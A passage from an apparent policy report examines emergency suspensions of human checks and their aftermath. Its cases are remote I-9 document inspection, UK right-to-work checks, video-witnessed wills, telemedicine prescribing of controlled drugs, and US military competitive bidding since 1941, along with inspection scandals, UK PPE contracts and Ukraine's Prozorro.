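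The independence assumption is probably too generous as well. E-Verify is good at rejecting an invented person, because no official record matches, but it is much weaker against someone who uses a real person's name, birth date and Social Security number. For passports and green cards, the system sends the employer the official photograph to compare with the one on the document. For most driving licences, according to DHS, it checks the identity information instead. An impostor could therefore present a forged licence with his own face and someone else's details. An employer who handled the card might notice the forgery, but under the video procedure nobody handles it.

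Supporters of the rule argued, with some reason, that physical inspection had never been as careful as it sounded. An employer can appoint almost anyone as its "authorised representative" to inspect a distant worker's papers. One commenter estimated that 54% of the representatives it had engaged since May 2022 filled in the employer's section of the form incorrectly. Trained staff on a video call may well do better than an untrained stranger holding the passport. Still, the 54% figure measures paperwork mistakes and is weak evidence of how many forgeries the representatives missed.

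Most of the 512 public comments supported the proposal, and many came from employers who expected to save money. Opponents warned that counterfeit documents would pass more easily on screen and that dishonest employers would gain an excuse for hiring people they knew could not legally work. One pointed out that an employee who works from home can still visit the office once. DHS agreed that this was easy for some workers, but noted that others live far away and that some employers have no office.

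DHS promised to watch fraud and error rates in its audits and to change the procedure if necessary. No published comparison of these rates seems to have followed. ICE did change the penalties on 16 March 2026, when it updated a fact sheet on its website to reclassify more than ten kinds of error as violations that it can fine immediately. Employers previously had ten business days to correct these errors, according to Morgan Lewis' *ICE Rewrites the Rules on Form I-9 Violations* (2026). They include failing to tick the box for the video procedure and using the procedure without being enrolled in E-Verify. Fines run from $288 to $2,861 per form.

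ICE changed its Form I-9 enforcement policy in March 2026 without public notice or a formal rulemaking. The US Chamber of Commerce's letter of 23 August, *Request for ICE to Reconsider March 2026 Form I-9 Enforcement Policy Changes* (Shen, 2026), argues that Congress meant to give honest employers a chance to fix clerical mistakes. The video procedure remains in place, and Foley & Lardner's advice to employers, *DHS Expands E-Verify Status Change Report and Substantive I-9 Violations*, treats it as available to any E-Verify employer in good standing.

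Auditors can tell from the ticked box which workers an employer examined by video. Without that record, DHS could not make the comparison it promised in 2023. The new fines for leaving the box unticked make the comparison more feasible, but they do not show whether video catches as many forgeries as in-person examination.

### Passports, signatures and wills

Britain, by contrast, accepted the checks made during its suspension. Until the suspension ended in September 2022, a new worker could send a scan of his passport and hold up the original on a video call. The Home Office at first told employers that they would have to repeat these checks afterwards, but it later dropped the requirement for anyone who had passed.

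The British government said it extended the suspension for the last time to give employers time to sign contracts with digital verification companies. It had allowed these companies to check British and Irish passports since April 2022. After the suspension ended, employers could no longer inspect a passport over video and had to either hold it themselves or pay one of these companies to check it. Britain thus rejected the method that the United States adopted ten months later, and accepted software instead. Both governments were responding to the same complaint from employers about remote hiring, and neither had published a test showing that its preferred method caught more impostors.

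A notary confirms a signer's identity and watches the signature, traditionally in person, so that a bank or a land registry can rely on the document. Virginia had let notaries do this by video since 2012, and many other states had passed similar laws before the pandemic. In March 2020, governors in states without such laws began allowing it by executive order. New York's order lapsed when the state's emergency ended in June 2021, and notaries had to meet signers in person again. The legislature then created a permanent electronic procedure, which took effect on 31 January 2023. More than 40 states now have permanent laws allowing notarization by video.

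These laws generally add requirements that the emergency orders lacked. A remote notary typically has to use software that examines the identity document, and must record the session. Investigators can later review the recording, which they could not do with an in-person meeting. But the notary can see only what the camera shows, and someone off camera could be telling the signer what to do.

The same worry applies more strongly to wills. The Wills Act 1837 requires a person making a will in England and Wales to sign it, or acknowledge their signature, in front of two witnesses who are present together. In September 2020 the government amended the law so that "presence" included presence by video, and backdated the change to 31 January 2020. The witnesses had to watch the signing in real time, then sign the same paper document on camera once it had been delivered to each of them. Ministers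 advised people to use video only as a last resort. They extended the arrangement once, to 31 January 2024, and then let it lapse.

A will witnessed by video after that date is invalid, although wills properly made during the window remain valid. Of the cases here, this comes closest to simply restoring the old check. The rule needs no inspectors, because solicitors know that a will made without the check is invalid. But a family may discover the fault only after the person who made the will has died, when nobody can correct it.

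Wills went back to requiring paper and physical presence, while deeds and hiring papers did not. Cost may explain some of the difference. A company that hires hundreds of remote workers a year saves money on each of them and has lawyers to argue for the change. Most people make a will only once or twice, and no business depends on their doing it by video. The people the rule protects are also dead by the time their wills take effect, so they can't complain if it fails them.

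### Prescribing without meeting the patient

The longest of these suspensions has not yet ended. In the United States, the Ryan Haight Act of 2008 generally requires a clinician to examine a patient in person before prescribing a controlled drug, one that the law restricts because people may misuse it. These drugs include stimulants, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and buprenorphine, which doctors use to treat opioid addiction. The examination gives the clinician a chance to refuse and makes it harder for an online business to sell prescriptions to anyone who fills in a form.

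In March 2020 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) began letting clinicians prescribe such drugs without a prior in-person visit. The agency kept renewing the waiver (Becker's Hospital Review, *DEA extends telemedicine prescribing flexibilities through 2026*), although under CEI's pattern it should have lapsed with the public health emergency. In 2023 the DEA proposed restoring much of the in-person requirement, received about 38,000 comments, and extended the waiver while it reconsidered. One reason it gave for the fourth extension, through 2026, was that a sudden return to the requirement would create a backlog of patients needing appointments (DEA, 2025).

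The agency could point to the recent lapse of separate rules that let Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pay for remote consultations. They expired on 30 September 2025 and were not restored for 41 days. Fierce Healthcare's *DEA issues 4th extension of telehealth controlled substance flexibilities* cites research that found remote consultations fell by 40% in some states. The lapse shows that an expiry date can restore an old rule overnight, and why officials are reluctant to let that happen. After five years, patients had found doctors in distant cities and clinics had organised themselves around video. In the restart-cost model's terms, patients would have borne much of the cost of restarting.

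The DEA issued a permanent replacement on 30 November 2026 (Landi, 2026, *DEA final rule creates long-awaited special registration for telemedicine prescribing*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), clinicians need a special registration to prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never examined in person. An ordinary registration covers the less tightly restricted drugs, in schedules III to V. Specialists such as psychiatrists and hospice doctors can apply for an advanced one that also covers schedule II, which contains most stimulants and strong opioids. Clinicians who have already examined the patient in person need neither.

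The old waiver continues alongside the new system until 15 August 2027, so the in-person examination is still suspended in December 2026. A different arrangement will then replace the waiver. *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that telehealth lobbyists think some of the new system's provisions could restrict access to drugs. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) describes those provisions as new hoops for psychiatrists.

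Clinicians will still assess every patient by video, as they did under the waiver. The DEA has added scrutiny of the clinicians, through the registration and records of what they prescribe. This may work well against dishonest clinics, which can write thousands of prescriptions, because their pattern of prescribing may reveal them more reliably than any single appointment would. But the data will come late. Pharmacies have until January 2028 to begin reporting these prescriptions, and registered clinicians have until January 2032, nearly twelve years after the suspension began.

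The table classifies each check as it stands in December 2026.

| Check | Suspended | Position now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hiring papers, employer outside E-Verify | March 2020 to July 2023 | Physical examination | Restored in law, with a retrospective check |
| US hiring papers, E-Verify employer that chooses video | March 2020 to July 2023 | Copies, live video and database | Replaced; some old cases rechecked only by video |
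| UK right to work | March 2020 to September 2022 | Original in hand, or remote digital check | Restored in law for manual checks, otherwise replaced; no retrospective check |
| US notarization | From March 2020, by state order | Video permanently allowed in most states | Replaced where the signer chooses video |
| Wills in England and Wales | January 2020 to January 2024 | Two witnesses physically present | Restored in law, and probably in practice; no retrospective check |
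| US controlled drugs | Since March 2020 | Waiver runs to August 2027 | Still suspended; replacement adopted |

None of the entries in the table is based on a count of cases, so they cannot show how many employers hold the passport again. Wills are the only entry for which there is strong reason to expect practice to follow the law. The table does suggest that Higgs's ratchet is too simple for checks of this kind. Officials loosened their own control and, in most rows, took some of it back in a new form, with databases and recordings that were not part of the check in 2019.

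### Impostors on the call

A video check can fail if the picture is fake or the person in it is using someone else's identity. In June 2022, over a year before DHS approved its procedure, the FBI warned that people were applying for remote jobs with stolen identities and deepfakes (computer-generated likenesses). Some employers had noticed that an applicant's lips did not match the sound when he coughed. Such clues have become less dependable. In April 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a researcher with no experience of image manipulation had built a fake face for live video calls in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer. Passing a hand in front of the face could still disrupt the fake image.

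Remote checks generally rely on data whose origin is hard to verify. Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell, observes in Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* that when a server receives a fingerprint scan from a remote user, this does not prove that the scan is legitimate or that anyone supervised it. Similarly, a manager on a video call sees images of a document and a face that have both passed through equipment the applicant controls.

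In July 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 discovered that a software engineer it had hired was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews, in which his face matched the photograph on his application, a stock picture altered with AI. He had also passed a background check, because the stolen identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. KnowBe4 caught him only when its monitoring detected malicious software loading on his new company laptop.

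E-Verify might not have stopped him either, because a record check confirms that an identity belongs to a real person who is allowed to work, and he had borrowed such an identity. The live call is supposed to confirm that the applicant is that person, but it no longer adds much if the applicant can alter both the face and the document.

Examining identity documents in person does not prevent all fraud. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, helped North Korean workers obtain remote jobs at more than 300 American companies between 2020 and 2023, using 68 stolen identities. She kept the companies' laptops running in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Prosecutors quoted messages in which she asked her contacts to find other people to do their physical I-9 forms, because she could go to prison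 for falsifying federal documents. A physical examination offers no protection if the authorised representative who conducts it is part of the fraud, whereas a video call with the employer's own staff would at least have had an honest examiner.

Most of Chapman's scheme also took place under the emergency deferral, before the permanent video procedure existed, so it is a poor test of that procedure. Known cases of this sort cannot provide a fraud rate for either method, but they do show that DHS's July 2023 finding cannot be relied on indefinitely. The security of a hologram changes slowly, while a convincing false face has become much cheaper to make since the finding, and the rule does not require the department to repeat the comparison on a fixed date.

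Some employers have already added in-person identity checks. KnowBe4, which still hires remotely, announced that it would send each new employee's laptop to a nearby courier shop, where the employee must show photo identification to a clerk to collect it.

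## Competitive bidding and inspection in wartime buying since 1941

Wartime purchasing tests Higgs's ratchet more directly than the identity checks of 2020 do, because bidding rules bind the government's own officials. The United States lifted its bidding rule for military purchases in 1941 and restored it in 1948, and official figures show how the armed services made purchases afterwards.

### What a sealed bid lets outsiders see

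The US government's traditional way of buying was formal advertising, now called sealed bidding. Handel and Paulson (1966) describe the steps in *A Study of Formally Advertised Procurement*. The buyer writes an invitation that describes what the government needs, avoiding specifications so narrow that they shut firms out, and publicises it early enough for firms to respond. Firms send in sealed bids, which officials open in public at a set time. Officials award the contract to the lowest bidder they consider "responsible", meaning able to do the work. The buyer may reject all the bids but may not negotiate over any of them.

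In a negotiated purchase, the buyer chooses which firms to approach. Cuneo and Crowell (1963), in *Negotiated Contracts*, explain that he may open each proposal as it arrives, keep it confidential, pick the best few and bargain with those firms. Negotiated purchases range from a five-dollar telephone order to a billion-dollar contract, and some involve real rivalry over price. A contracting officer still examines the price in either case, but the amount that anyone else can check differs.

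A firm that attends a bid opening hears its rivals' prices, so it knows whether its own was the lowest and whether it has reason to complain if the contract goes to someone else. The buyer also files a public summary of the bids, listing every price and the number of firms that responded. Handel and Paulson, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used these summaries to study 2,309 contracts without relying on the buyers' own accounts. After a negotiated purchase, an outsider may learn who won and at what price, but not which firms the buyer never asked for an offer.

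Formal advertising guards well against favouritism but does not guarantee a low price. In the RAND sample, 62% of the money went to contracts with four or fewer bidders, and 6% of contracts had only one. With so few rivals, a firm can bid well above its costs and still hope to win. Firms can also collude. The armed services referred 264 suspected antitrust cases to the Justice Department between 1953 and April 1961, very few compared with roughly seven million purchases a year. Public bids make suspicious patterns visible, such as several firms quoting the same price.

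Competitive bidding also leaves officials some discretion. At a congressional hearing in June 1961, Representative Martha Griffiths complained that the lowest *qualified* bidder need not be the lowest bidder, because the contracting officer decides who is qualified (Joint Economic Committee, *Progress Made by the Department of Defense in Reducing the Impact*, 1961). Officials also cannot tell from a bid how good the delivered goods will be, so the government relied on a second human check, the inspector who could refuse a delivery.

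### Lifting the bidding rule

The bidding rule had exceptions even before the Second World War. *Military Procurement Regulations* (Hollis, 1953), a lecture by an Army purchasing general, lists those that applied between the wars, including emergencies, purchases under $500, secret ordnance, aircraft, and horses and mules. Congress had passed them one at a time, and they did not form a system that could equip a large army.

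Congress began to relax the competitive bidding rule well before the United States entered the war. Bokel and Clark, in *Acquisition in World War II*, trace the first step to 1938, when Congress let the Army place "educational orders" without competitive bids, to teach selected manufacturers how to make weapons. In March 1940 it allowed the government to accept the three lowest bids on a contract instead of only the lowest, which brought more factories into military work. A few months later it let the Army buy supplies "with or without advertising". So bidding was already optional for much of the Army's spending when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

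Congress passed the First War Powers Act, formally *An Act to Expedite the Prosecution of the War Effort* (1941), eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Title II let the president free agencies from the ordinary law on making and changing war contracts. This power was to expire six months after the war ended, though nobody could know when that would be.

President Franklin Roosevelt used the power on 27 December, when he told the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission in *Executive Order 9001* that advertising and competitive bidding "need not be required" (Roosevelt, 1941). The agencies could also change signed contracts, even if they got nothing in return. They still had to report their contracts to the president at least every three months, and they could not pay a contractor a percentage of whatever it spent, an arrangement that had rewarded waste in the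 First World War. If they covered a contractor's costs and added a fixed fee, the fee could not normally exceed 7% of the estimated cost.

The suspension spread to civilian agencies. *Executive Order 9023* (Roosevelt, 1942) extended it within three weeks to the Treasury, the Department of Agriculture and the Government Printing Office, among others. On 31 January 1945, Roosevelt (1945) extended it again to bodies such as the Surplus Property Board and the Office of Contract Settlement, whose job was to wind down the war economy.

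By then the military bought nearly everything by negotiation, and there is a good case for this. In 1942 the government wanted more ships and aircraft than existing factories could build, so it had little use for competitive bidding, which chooses one firm and turns the others away. Preparing exact specifications and waiting for bids would also have taken months. But without bidding the government lost the public record it provided, and somebody had to find out by other means whether the government was getting what it paid for.

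### Inspectors at the Lockland engine plant

Ten months before Pearl Harbor, Senator Harry Truman of Missouri proposed an investigation of defence contracts, which he worried were going to large firms and to friends of officials. In March 1941 the Senate gave him a seven-member committee and $15,000. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program* describes how he invited the public to report irregularities and received thousands of letters. When the United States declared war, critics in the White House and Congress wanted to dissolve the committee. It survived, and much of its best-known work concerned factory inspection.

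In January 1943 Army inspectors complained to the committee about a plant at Lockland, Ohio, where Wright Aeronautical built aircraft engines. Wright belonged to Curtiss-Wright, the country's second-largest war contractor. The Army Air Forces had given the plant an "A" inspection rating, which made the company mainly responsible for inspecting its own engines. The Army kept only a small staff there for spot checks. Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945), an internal military history, quotes the committee's explanation that the plant had earned its rating under a highly capable chief inspector and kept it when the inspector left soon afterwards.

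The committee took 1,300 pages of testimony. One Army inspector said that when he objected to rough bearings, he was told that "during war time we couldn't be too choosey". Employees described managers deliberately misplacing the paperwork that identified bad parts so that the parts could go out as good ones. Time's *Truman v. a Giant* quotes the committee's July 1943 report, in which the committee accused the company of falsifying tests and forging inspection reports. The committee also said that the Air Forces had transferred inspectors who refused to accept material they knew to be faulty. If so, those inspectors were no longer an effective human check, because they could not stop an engine without risking their posts.

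The Air Forces ran their own investigation under General William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors. He found careless inspection but no proof that the plant had shipped many defective engines. The committee called this conclusion "wishful thinking" and pointed out that Knudsen had inspected the plant after the committee had warned the company about the worst abuses. Curtiss-Wright denied knowingly selling substandard parts. Time reported that the Justice Department sued Wright and eight of its officers for damages.

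The Air Forces restored the checks quickly. On 22 April 1943 they lowered the plant's rating to "B", told the company to double its engine test runs to their original length, and ordered a check of every engine delivered in the three months before 17 March. Roughly 30% of the spare parts re-inspected were outside blueprint tolerances.

Output then collapsed. The plant built 1,481 engines in April against a target of 1,800, and 829 in May against a target of 1,700. Time later reported that production had fallen 85% from its March peak. Wright blamed the stricter inspection, but a general replied that the standards for accepting an engine had not changed. A Navy official agreed that the plant had to correct the irregularities but thought the loss of output was out of proportion to them, because the engines were performing well in the Pacific.

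Later evidence partly supports the Navy official. The Air Forces followed engines built before the crackdown and found that one group of 100 had run for an average of more than 775 hours. They concluded that the engines had performed satisfactorily. But an average can hide a few early failures, and a failed engine can kill a crew. The Air Forces were also judging a lapse in their own supervision. The committee seems to have been right that people were faking inspections, but less clearly right about how dangerous the engines were, since some blueprint tolerances may have been tighter than the engines needed.

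Lockland was one of several cases. Carnegie-Illinois Steel sold faulty steel for ships and falsified its quality reports, according to the Levin Center, which studies legislative oversight. Defense Media Network reports that half of the wire and cable that the Anaconda company supplied to the Soviet Union under American wartime aid was defective.

At Lockland the inspectors were still on site and some were willing to talk, so outsiders learned about the errors while they could still act. The restart-cost model predicts that inspection will return quickly in such circumstances. It also explains why the return was so painful, because the rapidly growing aircraft industry could not find enough trained inspectors. The bidding rule had no comparable witnesses, since a firm not invited to negotiate usually had no way of knowing what it had missed.

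### Seventeen exceptions

Officials began planning the peacetime rules before the war ended. The War Production Board's Procurement Policy Board made the recommendations that led to the U.S. Congress's *Armed Services Procurement Act of 1947* (1948). Truman, by then president, signed it on 19 February 1948, and it took effect 90 days later.

The act restored bidding in law. It required the armed services to make all purchases by advertising, open bids publicly and give each contract to the responsible bidder with the most advantageous offer. It then listed 17 circumstances in which they could negotiate instead. Some were narrow, such as perishable food, medicines, university services and purchases of up to $1,000. The broader ones proved more important:

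- The first exception applied during a national emergency declared by the president or Congress, if negotiation was in the public interest.
- The tenth covered anything for which competition was "impracticable".
- The eleventh covered research and development, including equipment for tests.
- The fourteenth covered technical supplies that needed a large initial investment or long preparation, where bidding might mean paying for that investment twice or cause undue delay.

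The exceptions also differed in how much paperwork they required. To use the eleventh or fourteenth, an official had to write down his findings and send a copy to the General Accounting Office, the auditor now called the Government Accountability Office. Only a service secretary, under secretary or assistant secretary could decide to use the fourteenth. The first exception, which had the widest scope, was among the easiest to use, because the act required no written findings for it and the head of a service could delegate the decision to any officer.

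Before the law passed, the Senate committee and the Navy described its purpose differently. The committee's report called it a return to normal purchasing through advertised bids, with negotiation for limited categories. The acting secretary of the Navy, who drafted the bill, told a House committee that its main purpose was to permit negotiation whenever national defence or "sound business judgment" called for it. Cuneo and Crowell thought Congress had intended what the Senate report described, but that what actually happened was closer to the Navy's description.

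Tushnet argues that officials use a crisis to get what they already wanted. The Navy's testimony shows what one department wanted in 1947, but not whether it had wanted the same thing in 1937. Higgs would say that the services learned to prefer negotiation from the war itself. Either way, the people who would apply the act had helped write its exceptions and did not regard bidding as normal.

When Truman signed the act, he sent the same letter to the head of every agency it covered, warning that the act gave them "unprecedented freedom from specific procurement restrictions during peacetime". He feared that a natural desire for speed would lead to too many negotiated contracts and too much reliance on large firms, and wrote that "this must not occur". He asked the agencies to set detailed standards and to report each year how much they had negotiated under each exception.

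### Whether bidding came back

Thirteen years later, Senator William Proxmire asked the Pentagon for the record since 1948, and it supplied a table for the 1961 hearing. The figures below are shares of contract value. The 1962 figure comes from Cuneo and Crowell. Fiscal years then began on 1 July of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Total, $ billion | Advertised | Negotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
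| 1948, from 19 May | 1.5 | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| 1949 | 5.5 | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| 1950 | 5.4 | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| 1951 | 30.8 | 12.1% | 87.9% |
| 1952 | 41.5 | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| 1954 | 12.9 | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| 1957 | 21.0 | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| 1959 | 24.6 | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| 1960 | 22.9 | 13.8% | 86.2% |
| 1962 | 28.1 | 13% | 87% |

Bidding recovered only partly before the Korean War. In the first full year under the new act, the services bought about 30% of their supplies by value through advertised bids. Cuneo and Crowell say that most procurement had gone that way before the Second World War, though they give no percentage. The act had restored the check in law, but even in the calmest years of the period, with no emergency in force, the services spent more than two-thirds of the money under its exceptions.

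North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, five days before the end of the fiscal year. Over the next twelve months the services more than doubled the value of what they bought by advertised bids, from $1.5 billion to $3.7 billion, while negotiated contracts grew sevenfold. Bidding's share of purchases fell by more than half because the services put most of the new money through negotiation, which was faster.

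Total purchases fell sharply after the Korean War ended in July 1953, but bidding did not return to its level of 1949 and 1950. The advertised share of purchases rose no higher than 16.3%, in 1957, and then fell. The figures up to 1953 leave out contracts awarded abroad, which the services almost always negotiated, but the omission has little effect on the comparison. Such contracts made up about 5% of the total around 1960, and removing them would raise that year's advertised share only from 13.8% to about 14.5%.

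The most obvious possible cause is the emergency itself. In 1948 Truman had warned against overusing negotiation, but on 16 December 1950 he proclaimed a national emergency, which allowed every contracting officer to use the first exception. The emergency had no expiry date. It was still in force in 1963, when a member of the House introduced a bill to end it, and it lost its legal effect only in 1978, under the National Emergencies Act.

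Cuneo and Crowell report that this exception accounted for by far the largest number of negotiated contracts until December 1956. The Army had begun to restrict its own use of it earlier, according to Hollis, and regulations eventually confined it to programmes that reserved contracts for small firms and areas of high unemployment. The advertised share still fell from 16.3% in fiscal 1957 to 13.9% the next year, as contracting officers used the tenth, eleventh and fourteenth exceptions instead. This suggests that the open-ended emergency was not what had kept competitive bidding from returning.

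The emergency therefore made negotiation easy in the early 1950s but cannot explain why negotiation lasted. Ending the emergency promptly would probably have changed little by itself, because the act's other exceptions were broad enough to cover the same purchases.

### Whether missiles explain it

In its defence, the Pentagon said it had stopped buying the sort of thing that suits sealed bids. A bidder can price 10,000 pairs of boots from a description, but not a missile that engineers are still designing. Once one company has spent years developing the missile and building the tools, a second would have to start again at the taxpayer's expense. To save time, the services also began producing some weapons before the designs were finished. The department told the hearing that military research and development contracts had more than doubled in four years, to $5.6 billion in 1960.

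This defence is right about a large part of the budget. In fiscal 1960, aircraft, missiles, electronics and services made up $14.7 billion of the contracts worth $10,000 or more. Even if none of that could have been bought through sealed bids, it would account for only about three-quarters of the $19.7 billion that the armed services negotiated. The rest went to other things or to small purchases.

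The timing fits this explanation less well. Missiles rose from 5% of these contracts in 1955 to 24% in 1960. Aircraft purchases fell, but aircraft, missiles and electronics together, the goods supposedly unsuited to bidding, still grew from 49% to 61% of the total. Over the same years, the negotiated share of all contracts rose only from 85.0% to 86.2%.

The Korean War years fit the argument even less well. In its written evidence, the department said that wartime production had included a large proportion of standard products, and that the move to new weapons afterwards had "completely reversed" this. Yet the services negotiated 88.9% of their contracts by value in fiscal 1953, the last year of the war, slightly more than in 1960. They justified negotiation by urgency in 1953 and by technology in 1960. Both reasons may have been sincere, but habit probably played some part, since the justification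 for skipping the check changed completely while the negotiated share barely moved.

The advertised share of buying fell from 27% in 1950 to 14% in 1954, the largest lasting fall. The department began to publish contract values by type of equipment only in 1955, so it is unknown how much of that fall was due to jet aircraft and how much to habit.

Spare parts provide a more direct test, since a buyer with adequate drawings and the right to use them can put an established part out to bid. The General Accounting Office examined 1,670 aircraft parts that the Air Force bought through prime contractors, which bought them from subcontractors. The Air Force paid $66 million for parts that had cost the prime contractors $44 million. Some of the difference may have paid for real work, such as testing and managing suppliers, but Senator Paul Douglas, who chaired the hearing, thought the Air Force could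 have saved all of it by buying directly from the subcontractors.

Thomas Morris, an assistant secretary of defence, had just visited Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, where staff were reviewing 120,000 kinds of spare part to see which could be put out to bid. They had reviewed 14,000 in nine months and found that a quarter of those could be put out to bid immediately. Where they had done this, each dollar spent on the review saved about $40. But only about five engineers were available for the work, and they had other duties. At that pace, the full review would take more than six years.

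The rate of return at Tinker was so high that the cost of restarting competitive bidding cannot have been a sensible reason to leave it off. But the savings went into the general parts budget, while the engineers' time came from the base's own staff, so the people who would have had to restart the check had little to gain. Manufacturers' claims to own more than half of the services' drawings were also an obstacle, and Morris doubted that the services could ever open bidding on many of the parts whose failure would destroy an aircraft.

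Morris also objected to the measure itself. He argued that formal advertising was only one way of competing, and that some purchases the law called negotiated were competitive in the ordinary sense. For example, a buyer who needed lettuce quickly took several bids by telegraph, and contracts reserved for small firms followed all the rules of advertising except that large firms could not enter. Counting these and competition over technical designs, he estimated that 40% of spending in the second half of 1960 had involved some competition. This correction is fair and roughly triples the figure, but it still leaves 60% of spending with no competition.

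### Checks that took the place of bids

As bidding shrank, Congress and the Pentagon added other checks. Most of them examine the contractor's costs, and several do so only after the price is set.

Nobody knew in 1942 what a tank or a bomber should cost in mass production, so early prices were guesses, and firms often found that they could build more cheaply than expected. Congress created renegotiation, a retrospective check on price that let officials reopen these contracts and recover excessive profits. It revived the system for the Korean War and kept it for more than two decades. Unlike the emergency of 1950, the authority for renegotiation had to be renewed to survive, and it lapsed in 1976. The board that ran the system closed in 1979.

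The 1947 act let government auditors inspect a supplier's plants and books if its contract paid its costs plus a fee, and those of its subcontractors on similar terms. Such contracts grew from 13% of awards in 1951 to 43% in 1960, so the auditors became much more important. An auditor can confirm that a company spent $10 million on an engine, but can't easily tell whether another company would have built it for $7 million, which a rival bid would have shown.

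In 1962 Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act, which required suppliers to give cost data for larger negotiated contracts that lacked effective price competition, and to certify that the data were accurate, complete and current. If they were not, the government could reduce the price. The law relies partly on the contractor's word, but auditors can test the certificate, and a false one can be expensive. This makes someone answerable for the data, though it does little about inefficiency at firms that report their costs honestly.

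The services also tried to bring back bidding in a modified form. In two-step advertising, firms first submit designs without prices. Technical staff reject the unsuitable designs, and the remaining firms enter sealed bids. The Air Force had used the method for only about $70 million of contracts in two or three years. Griffiths disliked it because it gave officials one more way to disqualify a firm before anyone discussed price. She also got a Navy captain to agree that nobody could tell whether a firm rejected at the first step would have done the work well, so mistaken rejections, unlike mistaken approvals, would not be discovered.

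Negotiation became somewhat more open. The 1962 law required buyers to seek proposals from as many qualified firms as was practical and to hold discussions with every firm in serious contention. Under new regulations, losing firms could learn after the award how many others had competed and what the winner would charge. They could not see the other rejected offers, so they still learned less than they would have at a bid opening.

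The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 then dropped the old preference for formal advertising and gave competitive proposals, which allow negotiation, the same standing as sealed bids. It required "full and open competition", under which every responsible firm may make an offer. Seven exceptions replaced the seventeen. A buyer using one must usually justify it in writing and, for larger contracts, get approval from someone more senior. A firm that thinks the buyer broke the rules can complain to the GAO, and a prompt complaint normally halts the contract while the GAO decides.

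This is replacement as this report defines it. Congress stopped insisting on a procedure that the services had avoided for forty years and tried to get its main benefit in other ways. Giving rivals the power to stop a contract was probably the most valuable change, because they have the knowledge and motive to find faults. But part of the fourteenth exception of 1947 survives in the 1984 act, which lets a buyer return to the original developer of a major system if switching would duplicate large costs or cause unacceptable delay.

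The GAO found that the Pentagon awarded about 63% of its contract spending through competition in fiscal 2008 and 57% in 2012, and the share has been closer to half in more recent years. These figures can't be added to the table above because they include negotiated competition. They also include some contracts that drew only one offer. The nearest earlier equivalent is Morris's 40%, but he used yet another definition. More military spending probably involves some competition now than in 1960, but a large part still involves none, mostly because one company owns the design or has already built the previous batch.

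### Masks in Britain, eggs in Ukraine

British law already allowed public bodies to skip competition in cases of extreme urgency that they could not have foreseen, so ministers did not need to suspend the bidding rules in March 2020. Hospitals were running short of masks and gowns, and governments everywhere were bidding for the same stock. Britain's National Audit Office found that officials had awarded £10.5 billion of pandemic contracts without competition by the end of July 2020.

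So many firms offered protective equipment that officials set up a high-priority lane for those recommended by ministers, members of parliament and senior officials. About one in ten of these firms won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the rest. The High Court ruled in January 2022 that giving them this priority was unlawful. The government also published many contracts late, so for a time outsiders could not see who had won them. The court had ruled this delay unlawful in 2021.

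Buying without tenders was probably unavoidable in April 2020, because mask sellers would not have waited weeks for officials to compare bids. The failure to inspect what arrived is harder to defend. Tom Hayhoe, whom the government appointed to pursue pandemic fraud, reported in 2025 that undelivered or unusable protective equipment had cost £1.4 billion. Officials had taken as long as two years to check some of the stock, by which time it was too late to claim against many suppliers, and he thought the government was unlikely to recover £762 million of the money.

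One claim succeeded, against PPE Medpro, which had come through the priority lane. On 1 October 2025 the High Court ordered the company to repay £122 million for 25 million surgical gowns because it had broken its contract by not showing that they had been through a validated sterilising process. The company had begun insolvency proceedings the day before, so the government may recover little of the money.

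Ordinary competitive bidding resumed as supplies recovered. Since February 2025, a new procurement law has generally required a public body to publish a notice before it signs a contract awarded without competition. Public bodies can still use this route for urgent purchases, but rivals and journalists have a chance to object before the contract is signed.

Ukraine had more reason than Britain to abandon tendering, but returned to it sooner. Since 2016 its public bodies had bought through Prozorro, an online system that publishes tenders, bids and contracts. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the government allowed them to buy without tenders. Open tenders could have revealed to Russia where supplies were going, and many firms could not bid. In October 2022, while the war continued, the government again required open tenders on Prozorro for most civilian purchases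 above a modest value, with shorter deadlines and exceptions for urgent needs.

Ukraine could restart competitive bidding easily because the software was still running and buyers had used it until February. It also depended on foreign aid, and its donors cared about corruption. In the United States in 1945, after four years of war, many of the officers who would have to apply the bidding rule had little experience of peacetime buying, and nobody outside the country could insist that they follow it.

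The October rule still did not cover military purchases. In January 2023 a Ukrainian newspaper reported that the defence ministry had agreed to pay 17 hryvnias each for eggs that cost about 7 in Kyiv shops. The ministry denied wrongdoing, but a deputy minister resigned, and within weeks parliament required the ministry to publish prices for supplies other than weapons. A new state agency later took over the buying of food, clothing and fuel and moved much of it onto Prozorro. Arms contracts remain largely secret for obvious military reasons, which also prevents newspapers from checking arms prices as one did with eggs.

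## Relief payments and loans made before verification

In the spring of 2020, the governments that bought masks without tenders were also sending money to people and firms whose income had stopped. Checking each applicant first would have delayed the payments. Britain and the United States mostly paid at once and left the checks for later, relying heavily on self-certification, which means accepting an applicant's own statement in place of evidence.

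### The case for paying first

Some of the usual checks had become impossible. British jobcentres closed to most visitors, so staff could not compare a claimant's face with a passport in person. Over the following year, the caseload of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, doubled to around 6 million, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2020-21* of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). DWP had to process this surge with its existing staff.

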